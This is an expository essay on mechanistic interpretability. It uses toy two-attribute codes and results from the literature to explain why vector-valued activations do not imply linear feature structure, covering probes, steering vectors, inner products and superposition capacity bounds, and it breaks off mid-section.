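# Vector-valued activations and linear feature structure: why the first does not imply the second

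## Why a list of numbers is not yet a linear code

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list it receives and passes it on. The list at one layer for one input (and, in a language model, at one position in the text) is an activation vector, written h. In LLaMA-2-13B, the main language model studied in the LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, h has 5,120 entries.

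Interpretability research tries to work out what a network's activations represent. Much of it relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a network represents properties of its input as directions in the space of activation vectors and combines them by adding. Any list of numbers is a vector, however it encodes information, so calling an activation a vector doesn't imply that the hypothesis is true, even though the vocabulary makes it sound almost true by definition. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network combines properties by adding them.

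### What a vector space supplies

A vector space is a collection of objects that one can add together and multiply by ordinary numbers, subject to a few rules. For example, the order of addition makes no difference, and scaling a sum gives the same result as adding the scaled parts. Lists of 5,120 numbers satisfy these rules automatically. Adding two of them entry by entry, or multiplying every entry by the same factor, gives another list of 5,120 numbers. Any two activation vectors therefore have a sum, a difference and a midpoint.

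Being able to add two activation vectors doesn't give their sum a meaning. Suppose h₁ is the activation vector for a sentence about a cat and h₂ is the one for a sentence about an unpaid bill. The vector h₁ + h₂ exists, but algebra doesn't guarantee that it is the activation vector for a sentence about both, or for any sentence at all.

An uncompressed greyscale photograph is a list of brightness values, and averaging two such lists gives a double exposure, with both scenes faintly visible. A losslessly compressed file of the same photograph is also a list of numbers and holds exactly the same picture, but averaging two compressed files byte by byte almost certainly produces a file that no image viewer can open. The numbers can be added in either format, although adding them combines the pictures only in the uncompressed one.

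Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares activation vectors to the memory of a running program. Both are long lists of numbers that a reverse engineer can understand only after dividing them into variables that a person can think about one at a time. Programs tend to keep one thing in one byte, but a network's variables need not correspond to single entries of the vector, and nothing guarantees that they are encoded linearly.

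### Features, and four properties a code can have

Researchers hope to find features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle in an image or the fact that a text is in French. This definition is loose, and the literature has not tightened it much. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three candidates in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which popularised the linear representation hypothesis in its current form. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", although it looks like a mixture. If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes anything a protein-folding network might have discovered about chemistry that chemists have not. They prefer to count properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a single neuron, meaning one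 entry of the list, but they admit that this is slightly circular. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a permissive definition, in which a feature is a function from texts to numbers, whether or not any model represents it.

Elhage and colleagues rank four properties that a network's code for a given set of features might have, from least to most strict.

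A representation is decomposable when we can describe it in terms of separate features, each with a meaning that does not depend on the values of the others. This does not require any particular geometry, so a feature might be represented by a direction, a distance from the origin, or a position along a curve.

Linearity fixes the geometry. Every feature has a direction of its own, a fixed vector Wᵢ, and when the features take the values x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation vector is

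h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

possibly with a constant offset. Features combine by addition, and doubling a feature's intensity doubles its contribution; the well-known sum in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen" is a claim of this sort. The features themselves are almost certainly complicated, non-linear functions of the input. Only the step from feature values to activation vector has to be linear. A later note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) concedes that the 2022 wording ran together this additive behaviour and the further idea that each feature occupies a single dimension, and treats the additive behaviour as the deeper of the two.

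A linear code may or may not use superposition, which means storing more features as directions than the space has dimensions. If the feature directions are the columns of a matrix W, the code is in superposition when WᵀW is not invertible, which means that at least one direction is a weighted sum of others. One of the small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* fits five features into a plane this way, with the directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to one another, so activity in one feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. This interference is tolerable when features are sparse, because two of them are then rarely active together.

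Basis alignment, the strictest property, requires each feature's direction to lie along a single entry of the list, so that every feature has its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues expect decomposability and linearity to be widespread in real networks, but expect basis alignment and codes without superposition only some of the time.

Research on disentangled representations, which tries to train networks that keep the separate causes of variation in the data apart, makes a similar distinction between decomposability and linearity. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) starts from transformations, such as rotating or recolouring an object, and divides them into groups. In a disentangled representation, each group acts on its own part of the vector. The representation is also called "linear" only if each group acts on its part through linear maps. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled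 Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) states that the basic definition makes no assumption about the form of the action. The parallel is not exact, because a linear map here is multiplication by a matrix. This includes rotating a vector, which is a different operation from adding a fixed vector to it.

### Bending a linear code

A general argument shows why the first step of the hierarchy does not imply the next. If we start with a code whose features add and apply an invertible nonlinear function φ to every activation vector h, the new activations φ(h) are still lists of the same length, but their features need not add. The new activations carry the same information, since the inverse function recovers h. If the later layers of the network began by undoing φ, the network would even produce the same outputs.

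Addition, on the other hand, generally breaks. In the original code, raising feature i by one unit moves the activation vector by Wᵢ, wherever it started. In the bent code the same change moves it by

φ(h + Wᵢ) − φ(h),

and this usually depends on h, which is to say on the values of all the other features. The safe case is an affine map, φ(h) = Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t a constant shift. Then the shift cancels, the displacement is AWᵢ from every starting point, and the code is as linear as before. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, set out what such maps preserve: points on a line stay on a line, subspaces keep their dimension, and constant offsets stay constant, although angles and lengths can change. A curved φ comes with no such guarantee.

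This is only an argument that non-linear codes are possible, and there are reasons to doubt that training often produces them. Elhage and colleagues grant that one can construct non-linear representations and retrieve information from them with several layers, but their intuition is that this would be inefficient for networks. Even so, one cannot infer a linear code just from the fact that activations are vectors or that they contain all the information.

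The statistics of the activations may not help either. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove a related theorem about the hidden factors behind a data set. If there are two or more factors and they are statistically independent, then infinitely many invertible functions make every new coordinate depend on every original factor almost everywhere, while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. A method that uses only unlabelled data therefore cannot tell the factors from the blends. For example, rotating a round cloud of points from two independent bell curves by 45 degrees leaves its distribution the same, but each new axis blends both factors. The theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would change, such as a uniform one.

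A rotation is linear, so the example of the rotating cloud is more relevant to which features a code contains than to whether they add. The theorem also concerns arbitrary data-generating processes, and Locatello and colleagues point out that real ones may have structure that well-chosen assumptions could exploit. But in experiments with more than 12,000 models and seven data sets, they found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

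### Two attributes in two numbers

The smallest useful example has two yes-or-no attributes and an activation vector with two entries. Let a be 1 if a sentence is in the past tense and 0 if it is in the present, and let b be 1 if the sentence is a question and 0 if it is a statement. Here are three ways to store a and b in the vector.

| a | b | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
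| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |

Each code gives the four kinds of sentence four different points, so none of them loses any information.

Code A is h = (a, b). Turning a statement into a question adds (0, 1) in either tense, and changing a sentence to the past tense adds (1, 0) whether or not it is a question. This code is linear and basis-aligned.

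Code B is h = (1 + a)(cos(πb/2), sin(πb/2)). It is code A converted to polar coordinates, so tense sets the distance from the origin (1 or 2) and the question attribute sets the angle (0 or 90 degrees). The code is decomposable because distance alone gives the tense and angle alone identifies a question. But turning a statement into a question moves h by (−1, 1) in the present tense and by (−2, 2) in the past. Changing the tense from present to past moves h by (1, 0) for statements and by (0, 1) for questions, and these two displacements are at right angles.

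Suppose someone measures the effect of b on present-tense sentences, gets (−1, 1), and adds it to the past-tense statement at (2, 0) to try to produce a past-tense question. The sum is (1, 1), which is not a point of the code. Its distance from the origin is about 1.41 and its angle is 45 degrees, so under the code's rules it is 41 per cent of the way from present to past tense and halfway from statement to question. The true past-tense question is at (0, 2). Subtracting the additive prediction from it gives the interaction term, (0, 2) − (1, 1) = (−1, 1), which is zero in code A.

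In code C the second entry is a, and the first is the exclusive-or (XOR) of a and b, which is 1 exactly when they differ. To recover b one has to compare the two entries, because the sentence is a question when they differ. A first entry of 1 therefore marks a question in the present tense and a statement in the past. Here decomposability itself fails, at least for tense and question as the features, because the meaning of the first entry depends on the value of the second. Turning a statement into a question moves h by (1, 0) in the present tense and by (−1, 0) in the past. These changes cancel when averaged over both tenses, so a researcher who compared the mean activation for questions with the mean for statements would get (0.5, 0.5) both times.

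### Reading an attribute and storing it by addition

A property is linearly decodable if a weighted sum of the entries of h recovers it, with a threshold if necessary. The usual test is to train a probe, a small model that predicts the property from activation vectors, while the network stays fixed.

No linear probe can find b in code C. Suppose there were weights u and v and a threshold t such that u times the first entry plus v times the second exceeded t for questions only. The questions at (1, 0) and (0, 1) require u > t and v > t, so u + v > 2t. The statements at (0, 0) and (1, 1) require 0 ≤ t and u + v ≤ t, so u + v ≤ 2t, which is a contradiction. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* makes the general point that if a network has linear codes for two attributes, a probe can detect "both" and "at least one" by applying different thresholds to the same sum, but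 their exclusive-or needs a further direction and some computation to produce the values along it.

Code B is more instructive because a linear probe succeeds on it completely. The two entries sum to 1 in the present tense and 2 in the past, so a threshold at 1.5 recovers a. The second entry is larger than the first for questions and smaller for statements, so comparing them recovers b. A pair of linear probes would score 100 per cent on both code A and code B, although only one of them is linear.

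The converse also fails, because a feature in a linear code may not be linearly decodable. A single number can store both attributes as h = a + 2b, where a is 1 for past tense and b is 1 for questions. This is a linear code with "directions" 1 and 2, and it holds two features in superposition in one dimension. The four kinds of sentence have the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. A threshold at 1.5 separates the questions from the statements, but no single threshold separates past tense from present, because the past-tense sentences are at 1 and 3 and the present-tense questions are at 2.

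Garg and colleagues turn that observation into a theorem about how many dimensions a code needs. When a linear probe for one feature runs on a linear code, it picks up the feature's own contribution plus a little from every other active feature, in proportion to the overlap between the probe's weights and that other feature's direction. Accurate reading therefore requires each probe to be nearly at right angles to the directions of the other features. The directions need not be at right angles to each other, though people often assume they must be. For a code that holds m features, with at most k active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough if any method of reading is allowed, but the requirement grows roughly with the square of k if the reading has to be linear. Either way, a network can store far more features than it has dimensions, but requiring linear decodability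 on top of linearity substantially raises the number of dimensions it needs.

Even when a probe succeeds, the code may not have a feature for what the probe detects. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, borrows examples from neuroscience in which neurons represent coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, one possible code has sixteen neurons, one for each combination. A linear probe can detect red perfectly by summing the neurons for the red items, yet Olah thinks it wrong to credit this code with a "red" feature. The displacements between items support his view. Changing a red square to a blue one switches one neuron off and another on, but changing a red circle to a blue one involves two different neurons, so no single displacement turns red to blue for every shape. A code with four colour neurons and four shape neurons does have such a displacement. A third code gives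 each item one of the sixteen possible patterns of four on-off neurons, and a linear probe cannot recover most colours or shapes from it.

### Linear for which features?

Code C looks non-linear only because we took tense and question as the features. If c is 1 when a and b differ and 0 otherwise, the same four points can be written as h = c(1, 0) + a(0, 1), which is linear and basis-aligned, with no superposition. Code B is also linear if its features are "statement, with strength 1 + a" and "question, with strength 1 + a". Only one of these is ever active, and h is their sum along the two axes. Elhage and colleagues note in passing that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be, and that even their own constructed examples of non-linear codes can pass as linear ones "with more exotic features".

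The linear hypothesis becomes trivial if features can be chosen without restriction. If every possible input counts as its own feature, and that feature's direction is whatever activation vector the network produces for the input, then every network has a linear code. The sixteen-neuron code for coloured shapes is a mild example. Such a description is true but nearly useless, because nothing learned about red squares carries over to red circles. For the hypothesis to have content, researchers must restrict what counts as a feature, preferably before looking at the activations.

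*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) finds that published definitions are inconsistent on this and other points. It proposes that any claim of linear representation should name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. The survey includes a real counterpart of code C, a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes on this network were poor at telling black discs from white but almost perfect at telling the current player's discs from the opponent's. Whether a disc belongs to the current player is the exclusive-or of the disc's colour and whose turn it is.

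## What researchers mean by a linear representation

The 2022 definition of a linear representation combined two separate ideas, that features behave additively and that each feature has a single dimension. Olah points this out in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* and proposes calling a representation linear if its features behave linearly, however many dimensions each one has.

Other researchers have proposed their own definitions, which conflict even for code B. In this toy code, tense sets a two-entry vector's distance from the origin (1 or 2), and the question attribute sets its angle (0 or 90 degrees).

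### Addition and scaling

Olah describes linear behaviour using two properties. "Composition as addition" means that the network sums the contributions of different features, and "intensity as scaling" means that a stronger feature makes a proportionally larger contribution. Neither property limits a feature to one dimension. The days of the week could lie on a circle, for example, as long as the network adds the point for Tuesday to whatever else it represents.

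Scaling does restrict the shape. All points along a ray from zero through a point on the circle have the same meaning at different strengths, though a constant offset may shift the zero point. Only a change of angle can change the meaning, so a network that also used distance from zero to tell Tuesday from Wednesday would break this rule. Addition works if each feature's subspace is at right angles to the others, or nearly so under superposition, although the strictly necessary condition is more complicated.

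Olah points out in a note for Anthropic that most existing methods carry over to multidimensional features. Someone who probes for Tuesday, or adds a vector to make a model write about Tuesday, needs only the ray for Tuesday and can treat it as a one-dimensional feature. But if features did not combine by addition, we would have to reconsider basic questions such as how to interpret a network's weights.

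An early draft by Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, had prompted the note, and their final version adopts the distinction. They call their multidimensional features linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and non-linear only in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension. Their revised hypothesis is

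h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

where each fᵢ is a short list of numbers and each Vᵢ is a matrix that places the list in its own subspace, nearly at right angles to the rest.

Code B passes Olah's two tests if we describe it as a single feature, with the radius as its intensity and the angle as its position on an arc. Going from radius 1 to radius 2 doubles the vector at either angle, and the addition test is met trivially because there is only one feature. The same four points fail if we count tense and question as two features, because the interaction term is (−1, 1) instead of zero. The one-feature description is odd, since under it a past-tense question is a present-tense question at double strength, but Olah's two properties do not rule it out.

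Engels and colleagues set a stricter test, requiring a multidimensional feature to be irreducible. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Code B is reducible because statements lie on one axis and questions on the other. It would be irreducible if sentences filled the arc between the axes, for example with half-questions such as "I wonder whether she came" at intermediate angles. Olah also suggests looking for this continuity. If a model represented midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, he would take it as some evidence for one continuous feature rather than seven separate ones.

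### Pairs, probes and added vectors

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed another set of definitions in 2024, for concepts that come in opposed pairs such as "king" and "queen". As Lee and colleagues present them, there are three versions of the hypothesis:

- The subspace version requires the differences between the members of all such pairs to lie in a shared subspace, in the simplest case along one line.
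- The measurement version requires that a linear probe can measure the concept.
- The intervention version requires that adding a vector can change the concept, so that the vector for "king" plus some multiple of a gender vector lands near the vector for "queen".

The three versions give different results on code B. The question attribute satisfies the subspace version because the difference between a statement and the matching question lies on the same line in both tenses, although it is twice as long in the past tense. Tense does not satisfy the subspace version, because the tense difference for statements is at right angles to the tense difference for questions. Both attributes satisfy the measurement version, since a weighted sum with a threshold recovers each of them.

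Tense also fails the intervention version, because no single direction works for both statements and questions. For the question attribute, adding (−1, 1) works in the present tense and adding twice that vector works in the past, so the attribute passes only if the experimenter may choose a different strength for each sentence.

Lee and colleagues argue that intervention and measurement are nevertheless connected at any layer. Adding αv to an activation vector raises the reading of a probe with weights v by α‖v‖², where ‖v‖ is the length of v. This is true of any vector in any code. For example, let v = (−1, 1) in code B. The probe's reading on a past-tense statement is −2, and adding v raises it to 0, as the formula predicts. But its reading on a past-tense question is 2, and the new vector, (1, 1), doesn't correspond to any sentence. A steady rise in a probe's reading is therefore not evidence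 that the code is additive.

### How accurately a feature must be readable

A probe can succeed by a wide or narrow margin, and Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) give two definitions that treat these cases differently in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. A yes-or-no feature is weakly linearly represented if a flat boundary separates the activation vectors of inputs that have the feature from those of inputs that lack it. It is ε-linearly represented if some weighted sum of the activation vector's entries, plus a constant, is always within ε of 1 when the feature is present and within ε of 0 when it is absent.

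Researchers want the stricter definition because later layers have to compute with features, and features that are only separable may be hard to combine. Suppose one feature is present when the first entry of h is positive, and another when the second entry is positive. Inputs with both features sit at (0.1, 0.1) and (10, 10), and inputs with only one sit at (10, −0.1) and (−0.1, 10). For each feature, a line separates the inputs that have it from those that don't. But the midpoint of the last two points is (4.95, 4.95), which lies on the segment between the first two, so no line can separate the inputs that have both features from the others. Hänni and colleagues prove that in some cases even another layer of neurons cannot fix this. If the features are ε-linear, with readings x₁ and x₂, a neuron that outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes "both" with an error of at most 2ε.

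Both attributes of code B are weakly linearly represented. Tense also meets the ε-linear definition for any ε, since the sum of the entries minus 1 is exactly a. For the question attribute the best possible reading is

(h₂ − h₁)/3 + 1/2,

where h₁ and h₂ are here the two entries of h. It gives 1/6 and −1/6 for the statements and 5/6 and 7/6 for the questions, so the attribute is ε-linear for any tolerance above 1/6. If past-tense sentences were ten times as far from the origin as present-tense ones, instead of twice as far, the smallest achievable error would be about 0.41. A flat boundary would still separate questions from statements perfectly. The ε-linear definition therefore responds to the bend in code B, but only by degrees, and a researcher who tolerated errors of 0.2 would accept code B along with code A.

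Hänni and colleagues assume that activations are sums of feature vectors and treat readability as an additional condition, although the definitions alone don't require addition. Olah considered making approximate readability a third property of linear representations, but was not confident that it belonged there. Multidimensional features are the difficulty, because neighbouring points on a curve are nearly parallel, so a probe for Tuesday also responds to Wednesday. A network that needs to distinguish the two might bend the curve into extra dimensions, and the small components that researchers tend to dismiss as noise could then be essential.

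### Reading directions, writing directions and angles

A recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gives what is now close to the standard definition. A concept corresponds to a direction φ. Adding multiples of φ to the activations h influences the model's behaviour accordingly, and the projection of h onto the same direction, φᵀh, approximately measures how strongly the concept is present.

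In a linear code, the vector that adds a feature can differ from the vector that reads it. Replacing code A, h = (a, b), with h = (a + b, b) gives another linear code, in which past tense adds (1, 0) and a question adds (1, 1). To read the tense, a probe must subtract the second entry from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Projecting onto the tense direction, (1, 0), gives a + b, which mixes tense with the question attribute. Adding the probe's weights to h as a steering vector would raise a by 2 and lower b by 1. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with the features "cat" and "happy".

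Yao and colleagues turn this into a general argument about coordinates. As noted earlier, an affine change of coordinates, h′ = Ah + t, turns a displacement v into Av. A probe with weights w has to become A⁻ᵀw (the inverse of A, transposed), because only then does it give the same reading as before, up to a constant:

(A⁻ᵀw)ᵀ(Ah) = wᵀh.

In code A, the question attribute's displacement and probe are both (0, 1). After the change to (a + b, b), the displacement is (1, 1) but the probe is still (0, 1). The two matched in code A only because of the coordinates used there. They are easy to mistake for the same kind of object because a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, the only rule for converting probes into displacements that works consistently under all invertible changes of coordinates is the useless one that sends every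 probe to zero.

An inner product makes the conversion possible. This is a rule that turns two vectors into a number, and it determines lengths and angles; the ordinary dot product is one example among many. The linear hypothesis doesn't come with one. The tense and question directions have a cosine of 0 in code A and about 0.71 after the change of coordinates, although both codes are linear. A researcher who reports a cosine as evidence for the hypothesis has therefore assumed a geometry that the hypothesis leaves open. Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by the changes of coordinates under which they keep their values:

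| Permitted changes (shifts always allowed) | What they preserve |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map | Constant offsets, the dimension of subspaces, whether one subspace contains another |
| Rotations, reflections and one uniform rescaling | Also angles, cosines and leading principal components |
| Rotations and reflections only | Also distances, the size of a steering vector and the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder |

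(A sparse autoencoder is a model that rebuilds activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.)

Park, Choe and Veitch deal with the problem by choosing an inner product. Under their causal inner product, concepts that can vary independently of each other, such as a word's gender and its language, are at right angles. For the code (a + b, b), the same idea leads to the product

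⟨u, v⟩ = u₁v₁ − u₁v₂ − u₂v₁ + 2u₂v₂.

The directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) now have an inner product of zero. The inner product of (1, 0) with h is h₁ − h₂, which is the tense probe, and the inner product of (1, 1) with h is h₂, which is the question probe. The right inner product brings the three versions together because a single vector can then be used for both steering and measuring.

The construction uses the last step of a language model, in which the score of each possible next word is the dot product of h with an output vector for that word. The log of the ratio of the probabilities of "queen" and "king" therefore equals the dot product of h with the difference between their output vectors, so this difference can be used directly as a probe. Lee and colleagues point out that this is guaranteed only for the final layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the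 middle layers. The construction also needs pairs of opposites, and a feature like "the Golden Gate Bridge" has no natural opposite. Satvik Golechha and co-authors also object that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles anyway, and that rescaling the space so that its directions are uncorrelated can produce the same effect. Right angles between concepts are therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to keep the concepts separate.

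The architecture rules out certain measurements in some parts of a network. An attention layer, which moves information between positions in a text, compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors by taking dot products. In a standard attention layer, doubling the first entry of every query and halving the first entry of every key changes the cosines between keys but not the network's output. Yao and colleagues conclude that such cosines are properties of one set of weights, not of the function the network computes. The argument doesn't apply to the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, because this rescaling doesn't change the residual stream.

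Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, and that its geometry is a fact about the model we have. But they say that anyone who wants to conclude more should show that the geometry recurs across training runs. This seems a reasonable demand in practice for claims about cosines. It doesn't affect the additive claim, because constant offsets stay constant under every change in the table.

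### One model, one layer, one feature

Lee and colleagues want researchers to name the model, layer, feature and data in every claim of linear representation. The data matter because results can differ widely between tests. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, reached 75 per cent accuracy on one test of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", but less than 30 per cent on a larger one. Researchers also need to define the feature carefully, because "gender" can mean the difference between "king" and "queen" in one study and a model's assumptions about nurses' gender in another.

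Researchers also distinguish between forming a representation and using it. Formation requires a matrix W and a constant b for which Wh + b, where h is the activation vector, predicts the feature with an average error below a chosen tolerance. Use requires that a specified intervention on the activations changes the model's output in the way that a change in the feature should. Probes test only for formation, so they may find a feature that the rest of the network does not use.

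This definition makes claims much easier to test, but it no longer requires features to add. Lee and colleagues use "formation" to mean linear decodability, and both attributes are linearly decodable in code B. Code B can also pass the test of use, provided that the later layers decode it correctly. Rotating a statement's vector by 90 degrees turns it into a question in either tense, and the definition doesn't require the intervention to add a vector. A researcher who wants to know whether features add has to state that as a separate claim.

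### Some features or all of them

Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis by how many features are linear. In the weak version, some or many of the features that networks use correspond to linear directions, and in the strong version, all or the vast majority do. Smith considered the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative, since finding many linear features is weak evidence about whatever the search has missed.

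Smith also identifies a separate assumption, that people can understand the meaning of each direction in isolation. Together with the strong version, it implies that a large enough catalogue of features would describe a model completely. He doubts this for several reasons. A network might keep something like a loop counter, which has a clear role in the computation but matches nothing in the input. It might also follow a rule without representing it anywhere, as when a collection of heuristics produces legal knight moves in chess without any feature for how knights move. Adding features to the catalogue also doesn't always improve it. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, an autoencoder with spare capacity may list all nine combinations instead of the six real features.

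Lee and colleagues object that the weak version cannot be refuted, because a defender can reply that any feature found not to be linear wasn't one of the "some" features it covers. They counted 612 papers up to December 2025 that use the term "linear representation hypothesis", 447 of them from 2025, and found that many assume the hypothesis is true in order to justify linear methods.

The weak version of the linear representation hypothesis is that some features are linear. One clear example establishes this, and no number of failures with other features can refute it, so it is more a finding than a hypothesis, which is roughly how Smith treats it. Researchers go wrong when they cite it as a reason to use a linear method on a new feature, because it does not imply that any particular feature is linear.

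The strong version is easier to refute, but its defenders can also avoid refutation. Lee and colleagues count the circular representations that Engels and colleagues found as counterexamples, but a circle can be linear under Olah's definition. A defender can also redescribe the features until they add. Barez and colleagues make the weaker claim that the hypothesis is a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Fixing the features and the criterion in advance gives a clearer answer. If tense and question are the only candidate features and the criterion is addition, code B has no linear features, and even the weak version is false for it.

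## Reasons to expect linear structure from architecture and training

A network's activations would be vectors whether it stored tense and question as code A, code B or something far stranger. Still, researchers have found reasons to expect something like code A. Some come from the design of transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, and others from how training adjusts a network's weights.

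### A sum of components

At each position in a text, a transformer's residual stream begins as the embedding of the word there. Each attention layer, and each MLP (a layer of simple neurons), then adds its output to the stream. The activation vector at any depth is therefore a plain sum,

h = e + m₁ + m₂ + …

where e is the embedding and each m is the output of one component. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this a "deeply linear structure" and made good use of it. A layer starts by multiplying the stream by one matrix and ends by multiplying its result by another. Multiplying an early layer's output matrix by a late layer's input matrix therefore gives "virtual weights", which describe how far the late layer reads what the early one wrote.

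But this is a sum over components, and the linear representation hypothesis is about features. Each m is a non-linear function of the stream that the component reads, so the features need not add even though the components do. In fact, one MLP can turn code A into code B. Suppose the embedding supplies (a, b), where a marks the past tense and b marks a question. The MLP adds a constant (1, 0) and the outputs of two neurons:

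h = (a, b) + (1, 0) + max(0, b)·(−1, 0) + max(0, a + b − 1)·(−1, 1).

This gives (0, 2) for a past-tense question, and it also gives the code B points for the other three kinds of sentence. The second neuron is active only for past-tense questions, and the vector it writes, (−1, 1), is the interaction term of code B.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note, points out that even a network without a residual stream is "linear" in its layers' outputs if one gives the latest layer a weight of 1 and all the others 0. The sum also does not make interventions predictable. Adding a vector v to the stream at one layer does not simply shift the stream at a later layer by v, because every component in between receives a different input and writes something different. According to the note, residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions on which additive changes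 work well, but that would be an empirical finding and not a consequence of the design.

Normalisation is a further complication because it makes each feature's contribution depend on everything else in the stream. Before a layer reads the stream, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries and divides them by their standard deviation. For example, suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 1, at right angles to the rest of the stream, and we rescale the total to length 1. The feature's contribution shrinks to length 0.71 if the rest has length 1, and to 0.32 if the rest has length 3.

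The 2021 framework leaves out normalisation because one can merge it into the neighbouring weights, up to a variable scaling. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes a common workaround of treating the standard deviation as a constant. For a given input, this leaves the result unchanged and lets researchers divide it among the components, but the constant differs from one input to the next.

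In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed normalisation from OpenAI's GPT-2 models, which raised the largest model's prediction loss by 0.03. Researchers could then calculate each component's direct effect on the output scores exactly. But attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of changing a component's output, did not become significantly more accurate, as one would expect if much of its error comes from non-linearities elsewhere in the network.

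### What matrix multiplication makes cheap

A better argument is that most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which should favour linear codes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) gives several reasons. A neuron that compares its input with a template of weights responds more strongly to a better match, so its output naturally scales with the strength of a feature. A neuron in the next layer can read a linear feature in one step, whereas reading a non-linear one might take several layers. Linear codes may also help a network generalise from the cases it has seen to very different ones.

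Reading a linearly decodable feature takes little computation, which is a reason to expect linear decodability but not much of a reason to expect addition. A single neuron can detect either attribute in one step in both code A and code B.

The argument from generalisation does distinguish the two codes. Suppose a later layer learns to detect the past tense from statements alone. In code A it can check whether the first entry is above 0.5, and the same check works for questions. In code B the statements are at (1, 0) and (2, 0), so it would check whether the first entry is above 1.5. It would then classify all questions as present tense, because their first entry is always 0. A network with code B would have to learn to detect tense separately for statements and questions. This is a reason to expect training to favour addition when an attribute has the same consequences in many contexts. How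 strongly it does so in practice is less clear. Lee and colleagues describe the idea that networks favour retrieval that takes little computation as largely speculative.

### How much room a linear code has

The argument from ease of reading depends on a network being able to easily read whatever it stores linearly. The February 2026 theorems by Garg and colleagues show how many dimensions this takes for m features with at most k active at once. If any method of reading is allowed, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. The classical method then searches through all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed h and picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. A layer cannot do this with a single matrix multiplication.

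If a weighted sum must instead recover each feature with error below ε, the number of dimensions needed is at most proportional to k² log m / ε² and, for fixed ε, at least proportional to (k²/log k) log(m/k).

The upper bound comes from choosing directions at random. Every feature gets a vector with d entries, each 1/√d or −1/√d, chosen by coin flip. These vectors have length 1, and in a high-dimensional space any two are nearly at right angles. If no two overlap by more than ε/k, k active features can change a reading by at most ε. To prove the lower bound, Garg and colleagues use a theorem by Noga Alon, which implies that features in too few dimensions must interfere. They then use a result from graph theory to find one probe on which k features all interfere in the same direction.

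The proof of the upper bound contains enough detail to work out numbers. It shows that 4k² ln m / ε² dimensions are sufficient. With ε = 0.5, which is just accurate enough to tell whether a feature is present, this gives:

| Features (m) | Active at once (k) | Dimensions sufficient for linear reading | k ln(m/k), for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | about 22,100 | 115 |
| 1 million | 20 | about 88,400 | 216 |
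| 1 billion | 10 | about 33,200 | 184 |

The last column leaves out an unknown constant factor, so only its growth is meaningful. Storing a thousand times as many features takes only 50 per cent more dimensions, but doubling the number of features active at once quadruples the requirement for linear reading and slightly less than doubles the other requirement.

By the same formula, the 5,120 dimensions of LLaMA-2-13B guarantee accurate linear reading of a million features only if no more than four are active at once. The guarantee covers the worst case, in which all the active features push a reading the same way, but usually their effects partly cancel. With random directions and 100 active features, the typical error in 5,120 dimensions is about √(100/5120), or 0.14.

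Garg and colleagues also show that adding a threshold and an activation function to the probe does not change the growth rate of the lower bound, so the bound applies to ordinary neurons. Their theorems assume that the network stores features linearly. The large capacity makes the hypothesis more plausible, but it is not a reason to expect training to produce a linear code.

### Deriving parallel directions from next-word prediction

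Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, tried to give that reason. They replace language with a simple model of hidden yes-or-no concepts, such as whether someone is royal or whether they are male. Each word corresponds to one setting of all the concepts. A context settles some concepts and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender.

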